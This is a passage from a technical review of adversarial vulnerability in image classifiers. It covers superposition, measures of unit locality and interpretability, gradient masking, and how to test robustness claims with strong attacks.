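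Now let an attacker change every feature by $\delta$. To raise the readout of feature 1 as far as possible, the attacker increases features 1, 2 and 5 and decreases features 3 and 4. The readout before the bias moves by

$$\delta\,(1 + 2 \times 0.309 + 2 \times 0.809) \approx 3.24\,\delta$$

In an orthogonal code, whose directions are all at right angles, it would move by only $\delta$. If $\delta$ is 0.1 and feature 2 is active as before, the readout for feature 1 is 0.32, although its true value is 0.1. Interference from feature 2 has already offset the bias, so it gives no protection. On a blank input, the same attack would produce a readout of only 0.01.

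The full factor of 3.24 requires features 3 and 4 to decrease. If they are already at zero and can't become negative, the factor is 1.62. With a Euclidean budget, the attacker achieves about 1.58 times what the same budget achieves against an orthogonal code. The factor grows with crowding. For 100 random directions in 20 dimensions, the average absolute overlap is about 0.18, and a max-norm attacker could move one readout by roughly $19\,\delta$. Training can find better arrangements than random ones, but it can't remove the overlap.

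This is the same sum as in the linearity hypothesis, with the overlaps as weights. Superposition also gives a reason why a readout meant for one feature would have so many non-zero weights on others.

In the calculation, the attacker controls the features directly, but in an image classifier the attacker controls only pixels, and changing one pixel alters many features in proportions set by the earlier layers. The pentagon therefore shows how a readout would respond to a harmful combination of features, but not whether a small change to an image can produce that combination. Gorton and Lewis suggest that an attacker can exploit interference at each layer in turn, so that errors from one layer become part of the attack on the next.

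### Raising and lowering superposition in small networks

Elhage and colleagues attacked their small networks with perturbations limited to 10% of the average input's Euclidean length. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. They had to calculate the attacks from $W^\top W$ because most ReLUs were at zero for very sparse inputs, which left a gradient attack with no gradient to use. They were reluctant to say how far the result explains adversarial examples in practice.

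Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment to 100 features and 20 hidden units. They trained 30 networks, varying the share of active features in the data from 100% to 10%, because sparser data leads to more superposition. Their main attack added a little noise to avoid gradient masking, then took a single gradient step. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a marked dip where the features formed antipodal pairs, which point in exactly opposite directions. They don't explain the dip. One possible reason is that each feature then overlaps with only one other, and an active feature pushes its partner's readout so far below zero that a small attack can't raise it above the threshold.

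Making the data sparser changes the inputs as well as the superposition, so the change in inputs might have affected vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should bias the result against their hypothesis, because sparser inputs activate fewer ReLUs for an attack to act through. A second experiment partly avoids the problem by comparing ordinary and adversarially trained networks on equally sparse data. In adversarial training, half of the loss came from clean inputs and half from attacked ones. The adversarially trained networks had less superposition than the ordinary ones, with about half as much interference between features on average.

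Those robust networks were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition, so the arrangement of the features probably matters as well as their number. Elimadi found that the features that remained after adversarial training tended to have a total interference near −1, as they would in antipodal pairs. Elimadi looked only at a middle range of sparsity, where training with and without attacks gave different results. When at least 98% of feature values were zero, networks represented all 100 features with either kind of training. Adversarial training also does not easily remove superposition altogether. In a brief trial, Elhage and colleagues needed large attacks, up to 80% of the input's length, to do so.

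### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

To study classification rather than the reconstruction of a list of numbers, Stevinson and colleagues built a small task in which they could still calculate everything. Each input has one block of numbers per class, and each number in a block counts as evidence for that class. The correct answer is the class with the largest total (the argmax). Because this answer can be recalculated after an attack, a change that alters the correct answer doesn't count as an adversarial example.

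The network encodes the input as $h = W_e x$, using $m$ hidden units, and computes a score $z_c = w_c^\top h$ for each of $k$ classes. When $k$ is larger than $m$, the class directions $w_c$ must overlap. To change the answer from a source class $s$ to a target class $t$, an attacker needs to increase $z_t - z_s$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes this difference by

$$(w_t - w_s)^\top W_e\, \delta$$

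This is the dot product of $\delta$ with the vector $W_e^\top (w_t - w_s)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a dot product between vectors of fixed length is largest when they point the same way. The best attack with a Euclidean budget of $\epsilon$ is therefore

$$\delta^* = \epsilon\, \frac{W_e^\top (w_t - w_s)}{\|W_e^\top (w_t - w_s)\|_2}$$

In the trained networks, the encoder direction for each piece of evidence was close to the direction of its class. The attack therefore changes the evidence for any class $c$ roughly in proportion to $w_c^\top (w_t - w_s)$, even if $c$ is neither the source nor the target.

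Two networks that both fit three classes into two units can have different weaknesses, depending on how the classes are arranged. Suppose class 1 has direction $(1, 0)$ and class 2 has direction $(0, 1)$. If class 3 lies halfway between them, the best attack from class 1 to class 2 does not change the evidence for class 3. If class 3 points along $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ instead, the same attack reduces the evidence for class 3 by 1.41 times as much as it changes the evidence for class 1 or class 2.

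Stevinson and colleagues compared the formula with perturbations found by PGD. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 units, 0.96 with 30 in 10, and 0.92 with 90 in 30. Random perturbations scored about zero. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because in a linear network the gradient of $z_t - z_s$ is exactly $W_e^\top (w_t - w_s)$ whether or not the classes overlap, so an attack that follows the gradient should agree with the formula. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, agreed less closely, with a similarity of 0.55 for 90 classes.

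Removing the overlap was a better test. With as many hidden units as classes, the network learned directions at right angles, and 1,000 attempts at each of several budgets produced no adversarial examples. Robust accuracy fell steadily as more classes shared each unit:

| Hidden units | 1 class per unit | 2 classes per unit | 3 classes per unit | 4 classes per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
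| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Robust accuracy is below 100% even with one class per unit, perhaps because ordinary mistakes and attacks that changed the true class also lower it. Adding classes makes the task harder, which could explain part of the decline. It can't explain most of it, because the network with ten classes in five units had a robust accuracy of 87.2%, while the one with eight classes in two units had only 11.1%.

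The same geometry may explain why attacks carry over between networks. Rotating all the directions together leaves the angles between them unchanged, so two networks whose directions differ only by a rotation have the same best attack. Stevinson and colleagues varied how evidence for different classes occurred together and trained networks from different random starts. When the evidence was independent, the networks arranged the classes differently and only 5% of attacks carried over. When the classes formed pairs that were active together, 33% carried over. When each class tended to be active with its neighbours in a ring, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement and 98% carried over.

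This doesn't cleanly separate the superposition account from the fragile-features account. When neighbouring classes tend to be active together, evidence for one is also a weak clue to the other, and different networks could learn to use the same clue. Crowded networks are still vulnerable when the evidence is independent and there is no such clue, which better supports the claim that overlap alone can cause adversarial examples.

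### Evidence from image classifiers

Large classifiers have more classes than some of their layers have dimensions. ResNet18, a standard convolutional network with 18 layers, computes scores for the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photograph collection from 512 numbers, so the class directions can't all be at right angles to each other. No one has a list of the features in earlier layers, so researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that reconstructs a layer's activity using only a few features at a time from a large set of candidates.

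Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet18 networks that had received different amounts of adversarial training. With the same number of candidate features active, the reconstructions were more accurate for the more robust networks. They take this as a sign of less superposition and say they have no other explanation. Another possible explanation is that the more robust networks' activity varies in fewer directions, which could make it easier to reconstruct even if their features overlapped just as much.

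They also counted active candidates in the last stage of the network and found an average of 126 for clean images, 128 under FGSM and 351 under PGD. The PGD figure is consistent with attacks activating many features at once. But an autoencoder may need more candidates to reconstruct any activity that differs from its training data.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) found that adversarial training doesn't always reduce superposition. It used autoencoders to estimate an effective number of features, which gives less weight to features that are rarely or weakly active. Adversarial training as much as doubled this number on two-class tasks, but often reduced it on ten-class tasks, by up to 60%. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number fell by up to half in early layers and rose as much as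 fourfold in deep ones.

For the deep layers, this conflicts with Gorton and Lewis's conclusion, although the two groups used different data and proxies for superposition. Bereska and colleagues warn that their counts depend on how the autoencoder was trained and are better used for comparison than as literal totals. Still, if the increases are real, a network can become more robust while representing more features with the same units.

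Stevinson and colleagues avoided autoencoders by studying the last layer, where the class directions are known. They worked mainly with vision transformers, image classifiers that divide a picture into patches and combine information across them. They inserted a bottleneck of $m$ numbers before the last layer. They measured how each attack changed the scores of classes other than the source and target, and compared the changes with the pattern they predicted from the overlaps. For example, an attack that made a truck look like a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship".

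The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, with attacks limited to 2/255 per pixel. Overlap is the mean absolute cosine between class directions.

| Bottleneck width | Overlap | Correlation with prediction | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

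The correlation was highest in the narrowest bottleneck. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, it fell from 0.61 to 0.34 as the bottleneck widened from 20 to 100. Some of this pattern is unavoidable, because when ten scores all depend on two numbers, the class directions largely determine how the scores move when those numbers change. A high correlation shows that an attack's side effects follow the overlaps, but not that the overlaps made the attack possible.

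The robust accuracies are harder to reconcile with a large role for superposition in the last layer. Widening the bottleneck from two to ten cut the overlap by about four fifths, but robust accuracy rose by only 2.3 percentage points. As a share of clean accuracy, it fell from about 20% to about 15%. Accuracy on images with ordinary corruptions such as blur rose from 50.2% to 77.2%, so Stevinson and colleagues argue that adversarial vulnerability isn't just a general weakness of low-capacity networks. That is reasonable, but reducing overlap in the last layer also did almost nothing to stop the attacks. The attacks may have exploited overlaps in earlier layers, which the bottleneck didn't control, or a weakness unrelated to overlap.

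Similar patterns appeared without a bottleneck. Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay, a form of regularisation that shrinks weights during training. The number of directions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the network's representation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They suggest that ordinary regularisation may make networks vulnerable. However, the correlation doesn't measure robustness, and Tanay and Griffin found that more regularisation made linear classifiers harder to fool. Before reducing weight decay on this evidence, a designer would need to test the network against attacks at both the higher and lower settings.

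### A main cause or one cause among several

Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial vulnerability, partly because it could explain many known facts. On this account, perturbations look like noise because they activate many unrelated features, and adversarial training lowers clean accuracy because the network has to give up some features. Even the relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues fits, if an attack consists of small amounts of features that are useful on normal images. But the fragile-features account also explains several of these facts, so they are weak evidence for one account over the other.

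Stevinson and colleagues' small networks support their weaker claim, that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability. The tilted classifier, whose score is $x_1 + 20x_2$, shows that superposition isn't necessary, since that classifier is vulnerable without packing several features into too few dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues expect superposition to matter most where networks are short of capacity, since an attack succeeds through whichever weakness needs the smallest change. The present evidence supports their position better than the alternative, but it doesn't show how much of a normal image classifier's vulnerability comes from superposition.

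To settle that, someone would have to remove superposition from a full-size network and then attack it. Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition directly in real networks. Bereska and colleagues propose constraining it through the architecture and measuring the change in robustness. As of September 2026, Shi and colleagues still consider it an open question whether reducing overlap can make a network of fixed capacity more robust.

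The experiment is difficult because reducing overlap usually changes something else. If the number of units stays the same, the network may have to drop features, and losing fragile ones could improve robustness even if overlap did no harm. Adding units lets the network keep its features but also increases its capacity. In the argmax task, networks with five hidden units were more robust than networks with two at every level of crowding above one class per unit, so capacity also matters. A fair comparison would need two networks of similar size and clean accuracy that represent the same features with different amounts of overlap.

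One recent design nearly provides such a pair. According to Shi and colleagues, Kong and colleagues (2026) split units into several sparser ones while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed. This reduced the mixing of features within units and improved accuracy, although random splits worked nearly as well. Adaptive attacks on the original and split networks would test whether the separation also improves robustness, and the random splits would control for the extra width.

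## Measuring how local a network is

To test whether more local units make a network more robust, an experimenter needs to measure both locality and robustness. A network can be local in input space without having local units or local connections, so each sense of "local" needs its own measure. The same network can score high on one measure and low on another.

### Confidence between an image and noise

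Le (2019), in *Robust Deep Neural Networks Inspired by Fuzzy Logic*, tested locality in input space by blending a real image $x$ into a noise image $n$:

$$x(t) = (1 - t)\,x + t\,n, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

The tester plots the class probabilities against $t$. In a local network, confidence starts high and falls towards an even split between the classes as the image turns into noise. In other networks, some class keeps a high probability even when the input is pure noise. That class may not be the image's original one, so the plot should show both the largest probability and the probability of the correct class at each $t$. With 50 values of $t$, each image requires 50 passes through the network and no gradients.

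The test explores only one line, in a direction almost unrelated to the gradient. On MNIST, where nearly all pixels are black or white, uniform noise is at a Euclidean distance of about $\sqrt{784/3} = 16.2$ from any digit. An FGSM step with a budget of 0.25 is at most 7 long, or 43% of that distance. A network could stay correct and confident up to $t = 0.43$ and still misclassify the FGSM example at the same distance. An early drop in confidence is also not always good, because a digit with a little noise is still readable.

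A simpler test is the share of noise images that the network rejects:

$$R = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[\max_k p_k(n_i) \le 0.5\Big]$$

The bracket equals 1 if no class has a probability above one half. Le used 1,000 noise images, which keeps the sampling error below 2 percentage points. Le's rejection rates varied far more between training runs, with standard deviations of up to 35 percentage points across ten random starts on MNIST, so a result from a single network is unreliable.

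A high $R$ can also mislead. If the top probability is 0.49 on every noise image, $R$ is 100%, although the network is far from an even split across the classes. A network with low confidence on all images, including real ones, also gets 100%. Testers should therefore report the average top probability on both noise and real images. They should also repeat the test on noise that an attack has adjusted to raise confidence. The network that Hein and colleagues trained on plain noise would fail this test.

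### Comparing a unit's average responses

The class selectivity index measures how much more a unit responds to its favourite class than to the others. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, average each filter's response over all positions in an image, after the ReLU, and then over all test images of each class. If $\mu_{\max}$ is the largest class average and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ the mean of the others, the index is

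$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Suppose a unit's average responses to four classes are 8, 1, 1 and 0. The last three average 0.67, so the index is $7.33/8.67 = 0.85$. If the responses are instead 4, 3, 3 and 2, the last three average 2.67 and the index is $1.33/6.67 = 0.20$. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

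The calculation takes one pass through the test set. Leavitt and Morcos score a network by averaging the index within each layer and then across layers, so that wide layers don't dominate. They leave out the last layer, whose units have to be selective for the network to classify anything.

They acknowledge that a unit with a little information about many classes gets a low index. Conversely, a unit that responds to only one image in the test set has an index of 1, but it would be useless for recognising that image's class.

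### Requiring that classes don't overlap

Gale and colleagues used a much stricter criterion in 2018. If $h(x)$ is a unit's response to input $x$, the unit is local for class $A$ when

$$\min_{x \in A} h(x) \;-\; \max_{x \notin A} h(x) > 0$$

A unit counts if it responds more to every member of one class than to any non-member, or less to every member than to any non-member. The gap between members and non-members must be at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

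This needs no more computation than the selectivity index, but the result depends on the most extreme inputs. One mislabelled photograph can disqualify a unit, and adding test images can shrink the gap but never widen it. The criterion gets harder to meet as the data set grows, so counts of local units from data sets of different sizes aren't comparable.

Gale and colleagues used the criterion to test when ordinary training produces local units. Their networks had one hidden layer and learned to sort 500-bit patterns into ten classes. Members of a class shared a block of bits that were always on, and the other bits were random. In the standard set-up, there were 500 patterns, and the networks learned to output a distributed code for each class. All the networks reached 100% accuracy, and usually 0–10% of their hidden units were local. If 50 of the 500 patterns belong to a class, the probability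 that a unit separates them from the other 450 by chance is below one in $10^{69}$.

Several conditions changed the number of local units:

- **Shared bits.** When the researchers randomly switched off part of the shared block, local units became rarer. They disappeared when about 40% of the block was off.
- **Examples and sparsity.** Fewer examples per class produced more local units, as did fewer active bits outside the shared block.
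- **Dropout.** This training method temporarily removes a random share of units at each step. The average number of local units was 18 without dropout, 16 at 20%, 35 at 70% and 74 at 90%.
- **Output code.** When the output layer had one unit per class, very few local units formed in the hidden layer.

The effect of the output code matters most for image classifiers, which nearly always have one output unit per class. Gale and colleagues concluded that local units were unlikely just before the output layer and more likely in the middle and upper layers. The effect of dropout fits Page's point that duplicate local units help a network tolerate damage, but they do not help against altered inputs.

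A local unit forms where the members of a class share bits, but those bits need not represent the object itself. Gale and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to associate blue sky with tanks. A unit for blue sky could be highly selective for the tank class in the training set and still be easy for an attacker to exploit.

### A butterfly detector that misses most butterflies

Small networks with artificial data are a favourable case for finding local units. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) applied several measures to AlexNet, an early deep convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The measures used the responses of more than 5,000 units in the last three hidden layers to 721,536 photographs that the network classified correctly. None of the units met the no-overlap criterion.

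Other measures made the same units look highly selective. In the last hidden layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units tested had a selectivity index above 0.9. Another popular measure, precision, is the share of a unit's 60 most activating images that come from one class. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues had used this measure in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) to report that networks trained to recognise scenes learn units that detect objects.

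The measures can give very different results for the same unit. One AlexNet unit had a selectivity index of 0.92 and a precision of 0.98, meaning that 59 of the 60 images that activated it most were monarch butterflies. But those 59 were only 5% of the 1,241 monarchs in the data set, and another 72 monarchs did not activate the unit at all. When the threshold was low enough to include most of the monarchs, nearly all the images above it were of something else.

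The false-alarm figure is high partly because monarchs are rare. They made up 0.17% of the photographs, so if a unit accepted every monarch and only 5% of the other pictures, about 97% of the pictures it accepted would still not be monarchs. Informedness does not depend on how common the class is. It is the share of class members above a threshold plus the share of non-members below it, minus 1. The monarch unit reached 0.82 at its best threshold, so it is useful evidence of a monarch, but its false alarms make it a poor detector on its own.

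Recall at perfect precision is the best compromise for most purposes. It is the share of a class's members that activate the unit more than any non-member does. A value of 1 means the unit meets the no-overlap criterion, and lower values show how far it falls short. The highest value in AlexNet was 0.08, also for monarchs.

Some small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, do learn units that meet the strict criterion. In Gale and colleagues' 2020 paper, this happened when the networks had to remember several words at once, but not when they learned words one at a time. Remembering several items favours separate units because combined patterns can be ambiguous, as when a key and a shoe together look like a lamp in the two-unit code. An image classifier has to name only one object per picture, so it lacks this pressure. But the recurrent networks were also much smaller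 than AlexNet, which could explain the difference.

### Counting features per dimension

Packing is the number of features a layer represents relative to its width. For the small networks that compress a known list of features into $m$ hidden units, the usual measure is

$$\frac{\|W\|_F^2}{m} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i} \|W_i\|^2$$

Here $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and the squared Frobenius norm $\|W\|_F^2$ is the sum of all the squared weights. A feature's direction has length about 1 if the network represents the feature and about 0 if it drops it, so the sum roughly counts the represented features. Five features represented in two hidden units give a value of 2.5, and any value above 1 indicates superposition. Gorton and Lewis print the divisor as $n$, their symbol for the number of features (100), but it should be the number of hidden units (20). Dividing by 100 would give a value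 of about 1 even if the network represented every feature.

The calculation is almost free, but it requires knowing the true features, and Bereska and colleagues point out that it changes with the scale of the weights. If training makes all five directions in the pentagon 10% longer, the measure rises from 2.5 to 3.0 with no change in the number of features or the angles between them. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) instead counts features with a participation ratio of their lengths. For a list of sizes $a_i$, a participation ratio has the form

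$$r = \frac{\big(\sum_i a_i\big)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2}$$

Five equal sizes give 5 at any scale, and sizes near zero add almost nothing. If $r$ is greater than $m$, some directions have to overlap, and if $r$ is smaller, they may or may not.

For full-size networks, Bereska and colleagues calculate their effective number of features from a sparse autoencoder. They add up each candidate feature's activation over many inputs and divide by the total to get its share $p_i$. The effective number is then

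$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Four features with equal shares give $F = 4$, whereas shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give $F = 2.6$. Dividing $F$ by the number of units gives an estimate of the packing. In small networks, this estimate had a correlation of 0.94 with the known packing. It takes far more computation than the weight-based measure because each layer needs its own autoencoder, and any flaw in the autoencoder affects the count.

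### How much of the image reaches a unit

The theoretical receptive field is the part of the image that can affect a unit at all. Its width follows from the architecture. If layer $l$ has filters of width $k_l$ and moves them $s_l$ positions at a time, the width is

$$r_l = r_{l-1} + (k_l - 1) \prod_{i<l} s_i, \qquad r_0 = 1$$

Three layers of 3 by 3 filters that move one position at a time have receptive fields 3, 5 and 7 pixels wide. If the first layer moves its filters two positions at a time, the widths are 3, 7 and 11. Calculating these widths requires no data, but the widths don't show how unevenly the pixels contribute. A single operation that combines information from the whole image, such as attention in a transformer, makes the receptive field as large as the image.

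A unit's effective receptive field is the part of the input that has most of the influence on its response. One can measure it by taking the gradient of the unit's response, at one position, with respect to every pixel, and averaging the gradient's absolute value over many images. The size of the field is then the number of pixels needed to account for, say, 95% of the total. Each image requires one backward pass.

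Central pixels usually influence a unit most because more paths connect them to it. Along one dimension, three layers with filters of width 3 connect seven pixels to the unit by 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 paths. The middle three pixels have 19 of these 27 paths. In two dimensions, if all weights are equal, the central 3 by 3 square has about half of the influence but 18% of the receptive field's area.

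Only the theoretical receptive field can support a guarantee against patch attacks. The gradient describes only the effect of small changes, so a pixel near the edge of the field with a tiny average gradient can still have a large effect when a patch covers it.

### Two networks with the same outputs and different scores

Suppose a network has two classes and two hidden units. The first unit takes input from the left half of the image and the second from the right half. Every image of class A produces the responses $(8, 0)$, and every image of class B produces $(0, 8)$. Now add a layer that mixes the two responses:

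$$u_1 = 0.6\,h_1 + 0.4\,h_2, \qquad u_2 = 0.4\,h_1 + 0.6\,h_2$$

The responses become $(4.8, 3.2)$ for class A and $(3.2, 4.8)$ for class B. The next layer can undo the mixing exactly, since $h_1 = 3u_1 - 2u_2$ and $h_2 = 3u_2 - 2u_1$. The two networks then give identical outputs for every input, but most measures of locality differ between them. The table treats each class as one feature.

| Measure | Original units | Mixed units |
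|---|---|---|
| Confidence curve and noise rejection | Same | Same |
| Class selectivity index | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Gap between the classes | 8.0 | 1.6 |
| Features per dimension | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Cosine between the feature directions | 0 | 0.92 |
| Theoretical receptive field | Half the image | Whole image |

The mixed units have a selectivity index of only 0.20 but still meet the no-overlap criterion, whereas the monarch unit had an index of 0.92 and heavy overlap. Mixing made the feature vectors overlap almost completely, but it also shortened them, so features per dimension fell.

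Two networks that give the same output for every input have the same adversarial examples, so making units more selective can improve robustness only if it also changes what the network computes. The same is true of reducing the overlap between features, if there are enough units for a later layer to undo it. When there are more features than units, no later layer can recover all the features exactly with a linear map, so superposition could harm robustness even though simple mixing does not.

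### Whether people can recognise what a unit stands for

Designers often want local units because they expect people to understand them more easily, but ease of understanding is a separate question from robustness. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx et al., 2024) compared single units with distributed directions in two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. It found the directions using non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a layer's activity as a sum of a few non-negative patterns over its units.

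The researchers recruited 481 people for three experiments. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit or direction and nine that weakly activated it. The participant then chose which of two new images belonged with the strong group, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. In the first experiment, people could sometimes succeed by ruling out a category, for example by noticing that only the weak group contained monkeys. In the other two experiments, the researchers chose weak images from categories similar to those of the strong images.

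| Experiment | Single units | Distributed directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, original task | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, similar categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, similar categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

People did better with distributed directions than with single units every time. The directions became more interpretable with depth in both ResNet50 and VGG16, and they influenced the networks' decisions at least as much as the single units did. The two networks looked about equally interpretable when people judged single units, but ResNet50 looked more interpretable when they judged directions.

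Colin and colleagues also measured how close each direction $d$ was to a single unit. In a layer of $p$ units, its axis alignment is

$$\frac{\sqrt{p} - \|d\|_1 / \|d\|_2}{\sqrt{p} - 1}$$

where $\|d\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute entries and $\|d\|_2$ the Euclidean length. With four units, a direction along one unit scores 1, one shared equally by two units scores 0.59, and one shared equally by all four scores 0. The averages were 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16. Colin and colleagues take the lower value as a sign of more superposition in ResNet50. That doesn't follow from the score alone, since directions at right angles to one another can also be spread over many units.

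The percentages in these experiments overstate how well people understand single units. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) later repeated the original task in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replacing the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the range, which carry little information. Participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. The scores for distributed directions could also be inflated, perhaps by a different amount, so it is less certain how large their advantage is than that they have one.

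The 2026 study therefore used new tasks, in which participants either clicked where they expected a feature to appear in a new image or described the feature in words. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on six vision transformers. Models whose features responded in small, concentrated areas of the image were easier to understand. The rank correlation between this concentration and the clicking scores was 0.91, although six models is a very small sample. Concentration differs from having a small receptive field, because a unit in a transformer can receive input from the whole image and still respond only where there is, say, a wheel.

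A unit can also be recognisable without being selective. Gale and colleagues (2020) showed people computer-generated images designed to activate particular AlexNet units. Everyone saw dogs in the images for one unit, and the photograph that activated it most was of a retriever, but the class with the highest average response was "monitor".

### Units whose meaning fails under attack

A label based on ordinary photographs may not hold for adversarial ones. In *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, Dong, Su and colleagues (2017) made ten adversarial versions of each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, targeting the ten classes with the lowest predicted probability. For each unit in three networks, they compared the 1% of real images that activated it most with the top 1% of adversarial images.

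One unit in VGG-16 responded to birds' heads in real photographs. In adversarial images, it responded to various objects, most of which the network misclassified as birds. It did not respond to birds that the attack caused the network to misclassify.

To check whether this was typical, Dong and colleagues compared the classes of each unit's top real images with both the true classes and the attack's target classes of its top adversarial images. They counted related classes, such as two breeds of dog, as partly alike. The more closely a unit's real images clustered in a few related classes, which made its meaning seem clearer, the less its adversarial images matched them in content and the more they matched them in target class.

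Dong and colleagues' conclusion that these units don't truly detect objects is a little too strong, because the units do respond to the right objects in normal photographs. And if a network relies on its bird units to recognise birds, an attack that makes it answer "bird" will usually have to activate them. Still, a clearly labelled local unit can be what an attacker needs to control, so anyone who offers readable units as evidence of robustness should also check their labels on adversarial images.

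### Measures that follow robust accuracy

In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) tried to diagnose robustness from a network's internal activity. They trained 48 small networks on 1,000 MNIST digits, using one of three single-step attacks to train 45 of the networks. They measured how far each attack moved an image's representation, relative to the typical distance between two clean images. They also checked whether the altered image's ten nearest clean neighbours included the original, and whether the whole set of representations had shifted. They did not test any of the locality measures described above.

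When each network was tested against the attack it had trained on, the networks that lost the least accuracy had the representations that moved the most. These measures seemed to contradict accuracy because those networks faced a much weaker attack, which changed only the most sensitive pixel by the full budget and the others by less. At a budget of 8/255, this attack lowered an undefended network's accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, while FGSM lowered it by 23.2.

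When all the networks were attacked with FGSM at 32/255, the two rankings largely agreed. Networks trained on FGSM lost 32.6 points and had a relative movement of 0.206. Those trained on the weaker attack lost 72.1 points and had a relative movement of 0.300, and undefended networks lost 85.6 points and had a relative movement of 0.414. Relative movement follows robustness here, but it can't replace an attack, because the tester has to run one to compute it. It also depends on how the units encode the information. In the mixed network, the distance between the two classes is a fifth of what it was, while a change that raises both units equally keeps its full length. The relative movement is then five times as large, although the outputs are the same.

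Two other measures are linked more directly to robustness. One is the number of directions in Salvatore and colleagues' confident images, and the other is the selectivity index. Leavitt and Morcos changed the selectivity index directly during training and found that higher selectivity improved accuracy under FGSM and PGD attacks but reduced it on images with ordinary corruptions such as blur.

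## Testing whether a robustness gain is real

Leavitt and Morcos measured the benefit of selective units with FGSM and PGD, so their result depends on how well those attacks worked. Robust accuracy measured this way is an upper limit on the true figure, because a weak attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. Only a proof, such as the certificates available for patch attacks, gives a lower limit. The robustness of local designs is easy to overestimate because many of them use flat, saturated or discontinuous units, whose gradients give an attack little useful information.

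### How a poor gradient hides adversarial examples

An RBF unit outputs $e^{-r^2/2\sigma^2}$, where $r$ is the distance from the stored centre and $\sigma$ is the unit's width. At $r = 15\sigma$, 32-bit arithmetic rounds both the output and its gradient to zero. FGSM and PGD use the sign of the gradient, and the sign of zero is zero. If every unit has a zero gradient, the attack never moves the image, and the tester counts the image as robust.

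Other local units cause related problems. A unit that takes the minimum of its inputs has a nonzero gradient only for the smallest input, so the gradient gives the attack no information about the rest. A unit that jumps from 0 to 1 has a slope of zero on both sides of the jump.

These are all cases of gradient masking, in which a network has no useful gradient for an attack to follow. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) trace it to non-differentiable or numerically unstable operations, randomness, and very deep computations in which the gradient vanishes or explodes. They examined nine defences from a 2018 conference and found that seven relied on masking. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

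Gradient masking leaves a network's adversarial examples in place. For example, multiplying all of a network's logits by 1,000 doesn't change the order of the classes, so every adversarial example still works. But a difference of 0.2 between the top two logits becomes 200, the other classes' probabilities round to zero, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss disappears. An attack that increases the difference between two logits, without using softmax, still works.

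Gradient masking can happen by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) trained ordinary networks to tell marked from blank bubbles on ballots. Standard attacks on three convolutional networks failed on some images, even with no limit on the size of the change, because numerical errors had reduced the gradients to zero. Using a loss based on logit differences in the attacks solved the problem.

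### The test in order

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) starts with the threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities, because no experiment could contradict a robustness claim made without one. A reasonable threat model for a local network on CIFAR-10 counts any wrong class as a success for the attacker, assumes the attacker knows every weight, centre and threshold, and allows no pixel to change by more than 8/255.

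**The attack should use many steps and several restarts.** At this budget, PGD generally converges within 100 to 1,000 steps. Carlini and colleagues advise doubling the number of steps to check that the success rate no longer rises, and they report that at least ten random starts have worked well. An image counts as robust only if it survives every run of every attack. If one attack fools images 1 to 40 out of 100 and another fools images 31 to 70, each alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%, but the correct figure is 30%. Testers should also check their software. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found that PGD in four popular libraries returned the last image it reached, even when an earlier step had produced an adversarial example.

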